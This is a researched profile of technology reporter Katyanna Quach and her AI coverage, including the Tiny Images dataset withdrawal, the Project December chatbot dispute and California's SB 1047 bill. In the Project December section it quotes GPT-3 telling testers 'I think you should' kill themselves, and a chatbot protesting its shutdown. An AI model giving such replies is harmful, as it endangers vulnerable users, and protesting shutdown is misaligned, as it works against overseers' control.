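# Katyanna Quach: career as a science and AI reporter

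## Education and the AI beat at The Register

Katyanna Quach is a technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence. She trained in physics and reported on AI, machine learning and space for The Register, a British technology news site. In April 2024 she moved to Semafor, a news organisation founded in 2022. Most public information about her career comes from two short professional notices and from other publications that cited her stories.

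### The Register

Mike Magee and John Lettice founded The Register in London in 1994 as an email newsletter called Chip Connection. It became a daily online news source in 1998 and added a San Francisco presence in 2002. Its audience is large for a specialist site. The Audit Bureau of Circulations, which checks British publishers' readership figures, counted 468,000 daily readers and nearly 9.5 million monthly readers in 2013. In 2012, about 41% of page views came from the UK and 28% from the US. These figures predate Quach's AI reporting by several years, so they are only a rough guide to her readership.

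The site mainly covers information technology, and much of its writing assumes a reader who works with computers for a living. One long-running feature is a comic series about a vengeful systems administrator. Magee brought a tabloid manner to technology news, with jokes in the headlines, sarcasm about vendors, a vulture on the masthead and the motto "Biting the hand that feeds IT". The humour is closer to that of the satirical magazine Private Eye than to that of a celebrity paper. The Register also does ordinary news reporting. In January 2018 it broke the story of a serious design flaw in Intel's processors, which Microsoft, Apple and Linux developers then had to patch. Its science coverage has been criticised in the past. In 2010 Martin Robbins of The Guardian accused the site of misrepresenting a climate paper from the journal Nature.

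### From physics to AI reporting

Quach holds two master's degrees, one in physics and astrophysics from the University of Kent and one in journalism from City University London. Roush (2024) reports both in *Semafor hires Quach as a tech reporter*, a brief hiring notice for Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. The notice doesn't include her graduation years or the order in which she took the degrees.

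According to her Semafor author profile, Quach has reported on AI since 2017 and previously wrote about neural networks and space at The Register. (A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetical units in layers, and most current AI uses this design.) Neither notice gives a start date for the Register job, and her AI reporting could have begun elsewhere, so she may not have spent the full seven years from 2017 to 2024 at The Register. She was there by 14 February 2019, when the site published an article with her byline, but where she worked in 2017 and 2018 remains unconfirmed.

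Quach's reason for choosing the AI beat is also unclear. Her astrophysics degree is an obvious fit for reporting on space, but neither notice connects it to her AI work, and no interview or talk has been found in which she explains the change of direction. It is also unclear whether she published journalism before 2017.

### The range of the beat

Roush described Quach's job at The Register as primarily covering AI and machine learning, along with space technology and scientific breakthroughs. The articles that sources outside The Register link to her are about AI, so the evidence for her space and science reporting is the general description in the two notices. Her AI stories range from research papers to company announcements to government use of the technology.

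Nearly all of them depend on machine learning, which means building software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Suppose a developer wants a program that finds dogs in photographs. Writing the rules by hand is hopeless because dogs differ in shape and colour and are often partly hidden. Instead, the developer collects a great many photographs, each labelled with what is in it. The program guesses the label for each photograph, compares its guess with the correct one, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds, it can usually label photographs that were not in the collection.

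The collection is the training dataset. It matters to a reporter because the program learns what a dog is only from it, so problems with the labels tend to show up in the program's behaviour. Quach reported on this problem in July 2020, in a story about 80 Million Tiny Images, a labelled image dataset that its creators at MIT withdrew. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) credited the story to her by name and explained that developers had used the images to teach models to identify people and objects in still pictures.

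Quach's February 2019 article, *Roses are red, this is sublime*, covered GPT-2, a text-generating model announced the same day by OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. GPT-2 had learned from about 8 million web pages by predicting the next word in a sequence of text. This kind of training doesn't require people to label the data, because the word that actually comes next serves as the answer.

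GPT-2 was built to predict words, and it was news because it could unexpectedly do other things too. It could translate some English into French, even though OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from the dataset. That left about 10 megabytes of French in 40,000 megabytes of text, mostly quotations in English articles. GPT-2's translations were poor, scoring slightly below a crude word-for-word substitution, but the result was still rather striking for a program that nobody had built to translate.

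OpenAI also refused to release the full model, citing the risk of malicious use such as spam that filters could not catch. It gave selected press outlets limited access, which let them enter text and see the output. The Register evidently had this access, since the rest of the headline reads "We fed OpenAI's latest chat bot a classic Reg headline". Quach was not especially alarmed by the output. She wrote that people would fairly soon "realize something's up", and she found GPT-2 worse at answering questions than systems that look the answer up.

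That judgement was sound for long passages but too confident for short ones. Reporters at Vox and The Verge also found that the text wandered and lost coherence as it went on. But in an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink found that people could not tell GPT-2's short poems from human ones in at least some conditions. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who then also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

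Later accounts of GPT-2 also cite Quach's article for the cost of training it, about $256 an hour. OpenAI documented little about that rate or the number of hours, which is needed to calculate the total. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the training used 32 of Google's specialised chips for 168 hours, at roughly $8 an hour each. His figures match the $256 hourly rate and give a total of about $43,000.

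Two later stories suggest a wider range of coverage, but the evidence that Quach wrote them is weaker. An article aggregator lists both under her name, but no second publication confirms the byline. Other outlets covered the same events in enough detail to show what each story involved.

The first, from August 2022, is about undeclared swimming pools in France, where a private pool raises the property tax on a house. The tax authority, the DGFiP, used software developed with Google and the consulting firm Capgemini to look for them in overhead images. According to The Independent's *French tax investigators discover 20,000 undeclared private swimming pools*, a trial began in nine regions in October 2021, officials checked the results against land registry databases, and ten months later the authority had recovered €10 million. Gizmodo's *French Tax Authorities Used Google AI to Snuff Out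 More than 20,000* gave the exact count, 20,356 pools. The Independent described the pictures as satellite images, while *France*, from the German technology publisher Heise, described them as aerial photographs.

The €10 million combines two kinds of money. Heise split it into about €6 million of back taxes, which the state collects once, and about €4 million of property tax for the current year, which recurs every year. Dividing the €4 million by 20,356 pools gives just under €200 each. That fits the figure of roughly €200 a year for an average pool that The Independent took from the newspaper Le Parisien.

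A reader new to machine learning also needed to know that an image-recognition program can pick out a shape that resembles the pools in its training dataset, but can't tell from the photograph whether the owner has declared the pool. That requires a comparison with the tax register. Under the French rule, a pool is taxable only if the owner couldn't move it without demolishing it, which a photograph may not show. The program can also be expected to mistake other blue, rectangular things in gardens for pools. Heise cited a report in Le Parisien that the software still needed improvement, even as officials were planning to extend it to the whole country and perhaps to verandas and large garden houses.

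They did extend it. The DGFiP had estimated that national coverage would bring in a total of €40 million the following year. According to OECD's *French tax authority uses AI to detect undeclared pools* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the system flagged 140,000 unreported pools in 2023 and produced €40 million in extra property tax. The entry's summary is AI-generated and its total is the same as the earlier forecast, so some caution about the figure is reasonable.

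The second story, from January 2024, is a familiar kind of company news, in which a chief executive makes a bold claim at a conference. At a Bloomberg event on the sidelines of the World Economic Forum in Davos, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that future AI would consume far more power than people expected and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" in energy, as reported in iTnews' *OpenAI CEO Altman says future AI depends on energy breakthrough*.

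Machine learning needs so much power because the loop of guessing and adjusting runs on thousands of chips at once for a large model, often for weeks or months. The finished model then uses more electricity every time somebody asks it a question. What Altman meant by a breakthrough is less clear. He named nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and which no power station was selling to customers. (Existing nuclear plants use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei.) But he also named cheaper solar power and storage, and if a continued fall in the price of solar panels and batteries counts as a breakthrough, his statement is much less dramatic than it sounds.

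Altman also had a financial interest in fusion. He personally put $375 million into a private American fusion company in 2021, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says AI Depends On Energy Breakthrough*. At Davos he said that the need for a breakthrough "motivates us to go invest more in fusion". This doesn't make him wrong about electricity, but readers should consider the investment when they judge his forecast.

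The part of Altman's Davos remark about demand has held up well. By September 2025 OpenAI was planning data centres that would draw power comparable to 20% of the Texas grid, an interviewee told Fortune (2025). That grid typically runs at around 80 gigawatts, so the plans came to roughly 16. The part about needing a breakthrough looks weaker. Altman said at the time that use of ChatGPT had grown tenfold in 18 months, and no fusion plant had supplied any of the electricity. Power is still a constraint, but Afifi-Sabet, looking back at the Davos remark for the technology site TechRadar, called it one of several, with memory chips, optical parts and the connections between processors also holding up construction. In February 2026 Altman was still being asked about AI's electricity use, and he answered that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman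 gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*).

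## Reporting on a withdrawn dataset and a closed chatbot

Quach's best-documented story for The Register, published on 1 July 2020, reported that MIT had withdrawn the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset because some of its photographs were labelled with racist and misogynistic slurs. Other outlets picked up the story at once, and The Next Web quoted two passages, crediting Quach. In one, Quach blamed MIT's "cavalier approach" to assembling the data. In the other, Quach gave examples, such as the N-word for pictures of Black people and "whores" for pictures of women holding their children, and argued that labels like these were "baking prejudice and bias into future AI models".

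### How slurs became labels

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built the dataset to test the idea that almost any new picture will closely resemble some pictures in a large enough collection, so a program can recognise it by finding those matches. *80 million tiny images*, published in 2008, describes the method. For search terms, they took every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words and the relationships between them. A script sent the 75,846 nouns to seven image search engines, including Google, Altavista and Flickr, and saved up to 3,000 pictures for each noun. It ran for eight months and collected about 97 million pictures. The team removed blank images and duplicates under the same word, which left 79,302,017 pictures under 75,062 nouns. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than an ordinary thumbnail, and the whole collection fitted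 on one hard disk.

Each picture was labeled with the search term that had produced it, and nobody checked the labels one by one. The creators knew the labels were unreliable and called the pictures "loosely labeled". When they checked the results for 78 kinds of animal by hand, they found that the search engines had often returned unrelated pictures. They knew of methods for weeding out bad matches but judged them impractical for a collection this large.

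WordNet includes slurs, as dictionaries do. A slur for a person is a non-abstract noun, so the script searched for it like any other noun and labeled the resulting images with it. Image search engines of the time relied heavily on the text around a picture, so an insult posted online next to a photograph could become its label.

A partial remedy was available. WordNet marks some of its entries as offensive or derogatory, and in 2009 the team behind ImageNet, another large image dataset that takes its categories from WordNet, used those marks to remove entries. The filter missed many, as the team admitted in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), and they eventually judged 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. The same filter would not have removed everything offensive from Tiny Images, but it would probably have caught the most notorious words, and "cavalier" seems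 a fair description of collecting 79 million pictures without it.

The creators' own recognition method could pass a slur from the dataset's labels into its results. The program finds the 80 stored pictures closest to a new one and counts each as a vote for its noun and for every broader category above that noun in WordNet. A picture filed under "yellowfin tuna" also counts as a vote for "fish" and "animal". This gives some protection, because a photograph filed under a slur also counts as a vote for "person", so a developer who only asks whether a picture contains a person gets a harmless answer. That developer may never notice the slur, but one who asks for the most specific noun could get it as the answer.

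A neural network trained on the same labels would learn the link instead of looking it up. Whenever it predicted "woman" for a picture labelled with a slur, training would push it towards the slur. But such a network can only answer from the list of labels its developer chose, so one trained on the animals and vehicles alone would not produce slurs. Quach's wording allowed for this, since she wrote that systems trained on the dataset "may" label women that way. Neither Quach, in the passages quoted, nor the researchers behind the finding named a product that had done so. The Next Web illustrated the danger with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, but gave no evidence that the system involved had used Tiny Images.

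### What Prabhu and Birhane counted

*Large image datasets* (2020), by Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy start-up UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student at University College Dublin, brought the slurs to light. Most of the paper is about ImageNet, but a few short passages and a chart cover Tiny Images. The chart shows the number of pictures under some of the offensive nouns. Gizmodo Australia reported over 1,750 pictures under the N-word, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000, both well above the dataset's average of 1,056 per noun.

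The 1,750 pictures are about one in 45,000 of the whole collection, which may help explain why the dataset escaped criticism for so long. Other researchers had cited it more than 1,700 times by 2020, according to VentureBeat, and Prabhu and Birhane believed that theirs was the first critique. The chart covers only some of the offensive nouns, so it doesn't give a total. VentureBeat also found "rape suspect" and "child molester" among the labels. These are arguably worse than insults for the people in the photographs because they are specific accusations.

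The paper's complaint about consent applies to far more pictures than its complaint about slurs, which got the headlines. Prabhu and Birhane listed six large image collections and reported no consensual images in any of them. Torralba and colleagues had estimated that 23% of the pictures in their collection contained people, which comes to roughly 18 million.

Prabhu and Birhane examined ImageNet more thoroughly. They used software to pick out the categories most likely to contain sexual content, which left about 7,000 pictures for five volunteers to check by eye. All five agreed that 61 were pornographic or voyeuristic, including some taken up women's skirts. VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a later academic case study, both placed the upskirt photographs in Tiny Images. That looks like a mix-up, because the volunteers' list covers only ImageNet. Tiny Images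 did contain explicit material, though. Quach reported close-up pictures of female genitalia labelled with the C-word.

### The withdrawal

Prabhu and Birhane released their paper as a preprint in late June 2020. The Register then alerted MIT to it, and MIT took the dataset offline the same week, at first temporarily. Torralba apologised to The Register, explained that the dataset was offline so that the team could remove the offending images and categories, and said "It is clear that we should have manually screened them". MIT then clarified that the removal was permanent, as Robitzki reported for the technology site Futurism.

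The three creators gave their reasons in a letter on the website of MIT's computer science laboratory. Fox News and VentureBeat both say the letter appeared on the Monday, which would be 29 June, two days before Quach's story. The creators blamed the automatic use of WordNet nouns, apologised to anyone affected, and asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. They argued that they could not clean it because there were too many pictures, each too small for people to recognise reliably. Even if manual inspection were feasible, they said, it could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image.

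The argument from size is convincing. One person giving each picture a single second would need two and a half years without a break. The argument from smallness is weaker, since the whole project rested on the observation that people can recognise most scenes at 32 by 32 pixels. In the creators' own experiment, accuracy on colour pictures fell by only 7% compared with full resolution. (They did also find that small objects become unrecognisable when cut out of their surroundings.)

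Neither argument applies to the labels. Reading all 75,062 nouns would take about 100 hours at five seconds each, and the creators could then have deleted everything filed under an offensive noun without inspecting any pictures. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended this, following ImageNet's example. Doing so would have left offensive pictures under innocent words and done nothing about consent. Withdrawal therefore makes sense if the aim was to guarantee that no offensive pictures remained, but the creators could have removed the slurs without it.

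Accounts of what caused the removal differ. The Next Web reported that MIT acted after The Register alerted it. Gizmodo Australia attributed the claim about the alert to The Register itself. Lero, the Irish software research centre where Birhane worked, called the withdrawal a "direct result" of the research and did not mention The Register. Science Foundation Ireland also published Lero's press release, dated 13 July, as *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), so the two should count as one source.

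The Register and Lero each had an interest in their own part of the story, so the people directly involved are better witnesses. According to VentureBeat, the dataset's creators said that Prabhu and Birhane's audit had brought the problem to their attention. Prabhu and Birhane, who could have claimed the result for themselves, wrote in a footnote that they heard of the withdrawal "In response to the mainstream media covering a pre-print of this work".

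These accounts are consistent if the research produced the finding and The Register told MIT about it. If the Monday date is right, The Register's enquiry mattered rather than its published article, because the letter preceded the article. Quach is the most likely person to have made the enquiry, but the other outlets attribute it only to The Register. MIT might also have withdrawn the dataset without the enquiry. The preprint had been public for only a few days, so the university had had little time to respond to it.

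After withdrawing Tiny Images, its creators could ask people to delete their copies but had no obvious way to check whether they had. Two smaller datasets made of pictures from Tiny Images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in wide use. Their makers had relabelled the pictures because the original labels were unreliable, which should have stopped the slurs from carrying over. The education company DeepLearning.AI said in *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases* that it was not aware of biases in either dataset.

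### Project December

In early September 2021, The Register published a story about Samantha, a chatbot that lost access to OpenAI's technology after its developer refused the company's terms. It is unconfirmed whether Quach wrote the story. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), the fullest account in another outlet, credits The Register without naming the writer.

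Samantha ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 as the successor to GPT-2. GPT-3 works in the same way but has 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and writes much more coherently. OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2 but kept GPT-3 on its own computers. Outside developers sent text to OpenAI's service and received a continuation, subject to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could therefore cut off any product that depended on GPT-3 by closing the developer's account.

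To get a conversation out of such a model, the developer writes a few lines describing a character, formats the exchange like a play script, adds the user's message, and asks the model for the next line. The character exists only in the prompt, the text sent with each request. The model itself doesn't change, although Futurism described users as training or fine-tuning their own chatbots.

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built Samantha this way as a pandemic project in 2020 and named it after the AI assistant in the film *Her*. His website, Project December, let other people create their own characters. One user, Joshua Barbeau, made a simulation of his fiancée Jessica, who had died of liver disease in 2012.

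Jason Fagone had told Barbeau's story at length in the San Francisco Chronicle in July 2021, before The Register covered it. In Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, Fagone recalled that Rohrer began by emailing him odd paragraphs without saying that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had generated them. Rohrer later pointed him to a Reddit post in which Barbeau had shared part of his first chat with the simulation. People in machine learning tend to distrust published GPT-3 conversations because it is easy to print only the impressive ones. In Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica chapter 3 probes the ethics*, Fagone explained that he therefore obtained the transcripts as images Barbeau had saved from the site and took them to Rohrer as a first step in confirming that they were genuine.

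Before Barbeau, the journalist James Vlahos had built a similar chatbot, the "Dadbot", to preserve the stories and personality of his dying father. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), a paper on chatbots of the dead, nevertheless treats 2020 and 2021 as the turning point in public awareness, with Project December as the main example.

The Register added an account of Rohrer's dispute with OpenAI. The Chronicle article, published in July 2021, brought a rush of users, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Days after the article appeared, OpenAI told him it was concerned that people could make their chatbots racist or overtly sexual. The concern had some basis, since The Register found that Samantha itself could behave this way.

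OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project to prevent misuse or close it. The only specific condition Futurism reported was an automated monitoring tool, which Rohrer refused to install. On 1 September he posted OpenAI's email ending his access and called it Samantha's "death sentence". Losing GPT-3 left Samantha running on weaker models, and Rohrer then decided to close the chatbot himself. Headlines saying that OpenAI had shut it down were therefore only partly right.

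Gadgets 360 (2021) also reprinted Samantha's reply when Rohrer told the chatbot it would be shut down: "Why are they doing this to me?" The reply isn't evidence of distress, because a text predictor continuing a scene in which a friendly character learns of its own end will naturally produce a line like that.

Rohrer's objections to the rules, in his comments to The Register, were mostly about consent and privacy. He found the idea of a dangerous chatbot "laughable" and said OpenAI was taking "a hyper-moral stance". He said that consenting adults could talk to an AI for their own purposes. He accepted that some users had probably made sexually explicit characters, but did not think this was his business. He called a chat with a machine "the most private conversation you can have" because no other person was involved.

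OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment, so Rohrer is the main source for its side of the dispute. He said the company feared that a chatbot might tell people to kill themselves or how to vote. The second fear, at least, matches the company's public position. When the Chronicle story appeared, Business Insider's *A man used AI to bring back his deceased fiancé* (2021) reported a warning from GPT-3's makers that people could use it to spread misinformation. OpenAI had also cited misuse when it held back GPT-2.

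The fear about suicide was also realistic. Researchers at Nabla, a healthcare technology company, had tested GPT-3 on medical questions. When they asked it whether they should kill themselves, it generated the reply "I think you should", according to *GPT-3 Is No MD*. No patient was involved, and one bad reply is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 would give such advice, but it shows that the model could do what OpenAI feared. Consent does little to address this risk, because a person in crisis hasn't agreed to receive that reply.

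The problem with the privacy argument is that everything a user typed to Samantha went to OpenAI's computers, so the conversation was never private from OpenAI. Rohrer made this point himself, perhaps unintentionally, when he complained on 11 September that the company was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. Barbeau's simulation also arguably involved another person, Jessica, who could not agree to it.

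In an opinion piece in The Next Web (2021), a columnist sided with OpenAI, but for different reasons. OpenAI worried that the chatbot might do harm, while the columnist called Project December a "silly little snake oil project" that was hardly worth supporting and complained that the hype about GPT-3 had reached a dangerous level. Even a feeble chatbot can affect people who take it seriously, though, and Fagone had been "blown away by the obvious emotional connection" between Barbeau and the simulation.

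## Semafor and later work

Semafor hired Quach, who was based in San Francisco, as a technology reporter in spring 2024. Roush announced the appointment on 9 April, and Quach's earliest known Semafor article appeared on 16 April.

Semafor's technology coverage centres on an email newsletter that Reed Albergotti writes twice a week. Semafor describes it as a briefing on the people, money and ideas in AI and puts its readership at over 30,000 senior technology executives. This audience is smaller than The Register's and more interested in business and regulation than in running servers.

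Semafor also divides many of its articles into sections with fixed headings. The news comes first, followed by background, the reporter's opinion (under "Katyanna's view" in Quach's case) and a section called "Room for Disagreement". This makes Quach's opinions much easier to identify than they were at The Register, where a word like "cavalier" could appear in a news report.

Quach's author page at Semafor lists 13 stories. Several are about policy, including one on British universities that wanted $140 million from a new government for start-ups founded by academics. Two are about company strategy. One covers Microsoft's attempt to win PC buyers back from Apple, and the other covers both companies' interest in small AI models, which can run on a phone because they need less computing power. The research stories cover, among other topics, a warning against using AI to peer review academic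 papers and a test dogfight between an AI and human pilots. A US Air Force commandant would not say afterwards who had won the dogfight.

One of the research stories follows on from the Tiny Images affair. Withdrawing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Amazon researchers had proposed what they called "disgorgement", ways to remove the effect of bad data from a trained model. The idea was still theoretical when Quach reported it.

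### California's AI safety bill

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from such models. The bill would have applied to any model that cost more than $100 million to produce and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about nine and a half months to do that many.

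In a scoop on 5 June 2024, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein*, Quach (2024) reported that the California bill was driven by its backers' fear that a second Trump presidency would undo federal AI rules. President Biden had signed an executive order in 2023 that required companies building powerful models to conduct safety audits and share their test results with the government. A later president could cancel that order alone, but not a California statute. "Any executive order can be changed by any president," State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told Semafor.

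The bill was also tougher than the order. According to Quach, it would have required developers to swear under oath that their models could not carry out nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, was one of the bill's chief backers. He told Semafor that reducing those risks was a critical bipartisan issue, but that if Trump took a very strong stance against AI safety, "it maybe makes sense not to ally with [him]". Hendrycks was speaking for the Center, but he also advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety, and Musk was then a potential Trump ally. Quach added that Musk had given millions to the Future of Life Institute, another supporter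 of the bill. Trump's campaign declined to comment.

The headline's "driven by" is somewhat stronger than these interviews support. Hendrycks was talking about whom to ally with, not why he backed the bill. Wiener's comments support the headline better, because he said outright that Trump's team did not care about protecting the public from AI, so California should act. But Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the bill's supporters made a different argument, that California should set limits if Congress would not, which would have applied under Biden too. The link to Musk is weaker still. It rests on an adviser and a donation, and the article has no comment from Musk on the bill.

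Quach gave the bill's opponents a good deal of space. They objected mainly to its treatment of "derivative models". Companies such as Meta and Mistral release models that anyone can download and modify, and the bill would have made the original developer promise that other people's modified versions were safe too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others argued that companies would stop releasing models publicly if they risked criminal liability for somebody else's misuse. Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, worried that the bill would harm open-source AI, which he considered important to American leadership.

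This is a serious objection, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, just as MIT couldn't recall copies of Tiny Images. But this also helps the bill's supporters, because if nobody can undo a release, there is more reason to demand safety checks before it.

Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, an industry group, made two other objections. He said that developers would struggle to comply because AI's harms are hard to foresee, and that companies preferred one federal law to a different standard in every state. The second objection is less persuasive because Congress was not about to pass such a law.

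Quach found the plan "particularly interesting and unique" because it addressed the most dangerous risks, while other bills dealt with deepfakes or biased algorithms. But Quach thought companies would be hard to persuade while the dangers remained hypothetical, and reported that many interviewees doubted the bill would become law. If the bill failed and Trump scrapped Biden's order, Quach expected a gap in the regulation of long-term risks and doubted that companies could be trusted to govern themselves. Quach also suggested that Musk might persuade Trump to push for federal regulation.

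The bill got further than those doubters expected. Albergotti (2024) reported in *All eyes on California's AI bill* that the state's legislature passed it in August 2024, after amendments removed the possible criminal penalties and a proposed enforcement agency. These changes did little to calm the opposition, which by then included prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

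Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so both of Quach's conditions for a gap came true, though the hope about Musk did not. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and focused on requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

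Quach had returned to the election in July 2024, in an article written with Albergotti (2024), *The AI industry starts to focus on Donald Trump*. They reported that some technology companies were preparing memos on what to expect from a second Trump term. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told them it was hard to imagine strong American participation in international AI initiatives under Trump. An unnamed venture capitalist saw contradictory clues in Trump's handling of the pandemic, saying he had done little to help people's livelihoods but had been very successful in speeding up vaccines. Albergotti wrote the article's opinion section, so it is not evidence of Quach's views.

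### Encode Justice

Quach's Semafor interview with the activists Sneha Revanur and Adam Billen is dated 7 June 2024, two days after the SB 1047 scoop. Revanur, then 19, had founded Encode Justice at 15 to organise high school and college students around AI policy. Billen, 22, was its policy director. Its funders included groups connected to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

The organisation had just published AI 2030, a list of policies it wanted governments to adopt by 2030. In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, Quach (2024) asked which of them were realistic. Billen thought watermarks, which mark text or pictures as AI-generated, were among the closest to being adopted, because Biden's executive order had already endorsed them and people increasingly saw them as common sense. He also saw some movement in Congress on AI-generated political advertising. Revanur said a global AI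 authority would be one of the hardest to achieve. It would have to include the United States, the European Union, China and India, and she expected it to take years and face plenty of resistance.

They also wanted companies to let people opt out of AI features. Billen complained that Snapchat put its chatbot at the top of the home screen with no easy way to remove it, and that Instagram's search sometimes opened a chatbot instead of searching. He wanted people to know whether they were talking to a machine, for instance when they phone customer service. Revanur's concern about chatbots was more serious. Young people were turning to them in place of friends, family or mental health professionals, and some chatbots could not handle an emergency. (This is the risk that the Nabla researchers had found in GPT-3.)

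Revanur said that Encode Justice had talked to Meta and OpenAI, but that many companies engaged only superficially and then advertised their cooperation. The interview includes no reply from either company. It also has no section for Quach's view, so these opinions are all Revanur's and Billen's.

Quach asked how the two could know what a group as large as young people wanted. Revanur answered that Encode Justice ran workshops in high school and college classrooms and asked students how they used AI and felt about it. That is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it can't show how common they are, since schools that invite an AI policy group to run a workshop may not be typical. The interview covers the programme of one organisation, though its headline refers to what a generation wants.

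### Training text and the Mathematical Olympiad

In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, published on 16 April 2024, Quach (2024) corrected a prediction that had made headlines that week. A Stanford report had said that the largest AI models could run out of new text to learn from by the end of the year. Quach reported that Epoch, the research institute behind the forecast, had already changed its view. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, now thought there would still be enough public text in "five or six years". The original forecast had counted only carefully edited text, such as news articles and Wikipedia pages, but Epoch had come to think that rougher writing might be useful too.

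The reprieve was so short because, by Sevilla's figures, the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year while the amount used to train AI was growing by 200%, or tripling. The ratio of demand to supply was therefore growing 2.8-fold each year. At that rate, even a tenfold increase in usable text would delay a shortage by only about two and a quarter years.

Developers could also train models on text written by other models, but Quach called this risky, because a model's errors pass to any model trained on its output. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained a model on AI-generated text until a passage about an old church turned into a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails. Another option was to pay people to write new material. Albergotti (2024) later reported in *Inside the human data provider for every major AI firm* that OpenAI had been doing something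 similar since 2022, when it asked the staffing firm Turing for programmers to write code for GPT-4's training.

Quach thought the shortage might widen the gap between open-source and commercial models, because only rich companies could afford new data. She added that poorer developers can get around this by training on a commercial model's output, which usually breaks the owner's terms but is hard to prevent. Epoch AI has since published its revised forecast. *Will we run out of data?* gives 2026 to 2032 as the 80% confidence interval for when developers will have used the whole stock.

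The newest story on Quach's author page is about the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where Google DeepMind's AI became the first to reach a silver-medal score. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two programs called AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. Experts first had to translate the problems from ordinary language into specialised formal languages, which was help the students didn't need. In July 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), a version of its Gemini model solved five of the six problems in that year's contest and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Semafor's *Google, OpenAI models achieve unprecedented results at math competition* (2025) noted that some of the students still did better.

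### After July 2024

Quach continued to write for Semafor after the Olympiad report, including short signed newsletter items that her author page does not list. In one, on 3 July, she explained that Anthropic was offering to pay outsiders to develop new safety tests because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to repeat a test thousands of times before they can rule out chance.

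Quach's latest known bylines are on two items in Albergotti's newsletter of 7 August 2024. One is about a data centre near Paris whose waste heat was warming Olympic swimming pools, and the other rounds up Musk's lawsuits and political quarrels. No items are signed by Quach in the issue of 30 August or in that of 4 September, titled *Uncle Sam wants to know* (Albergotti, 2024).

Two issues without a byline are weak evidence that Quach had left, since a reporter may be on holiday or working on something longer. The author page still gave the title "Technology Reporter" in June 2026, almost two years after its newest story, but this is also weak evidence that Quach stayed, because news sites often leave such pages unchanged when somebody leaves. No later byline, new employer, more recent professional profile or announcement of a departure has been found.
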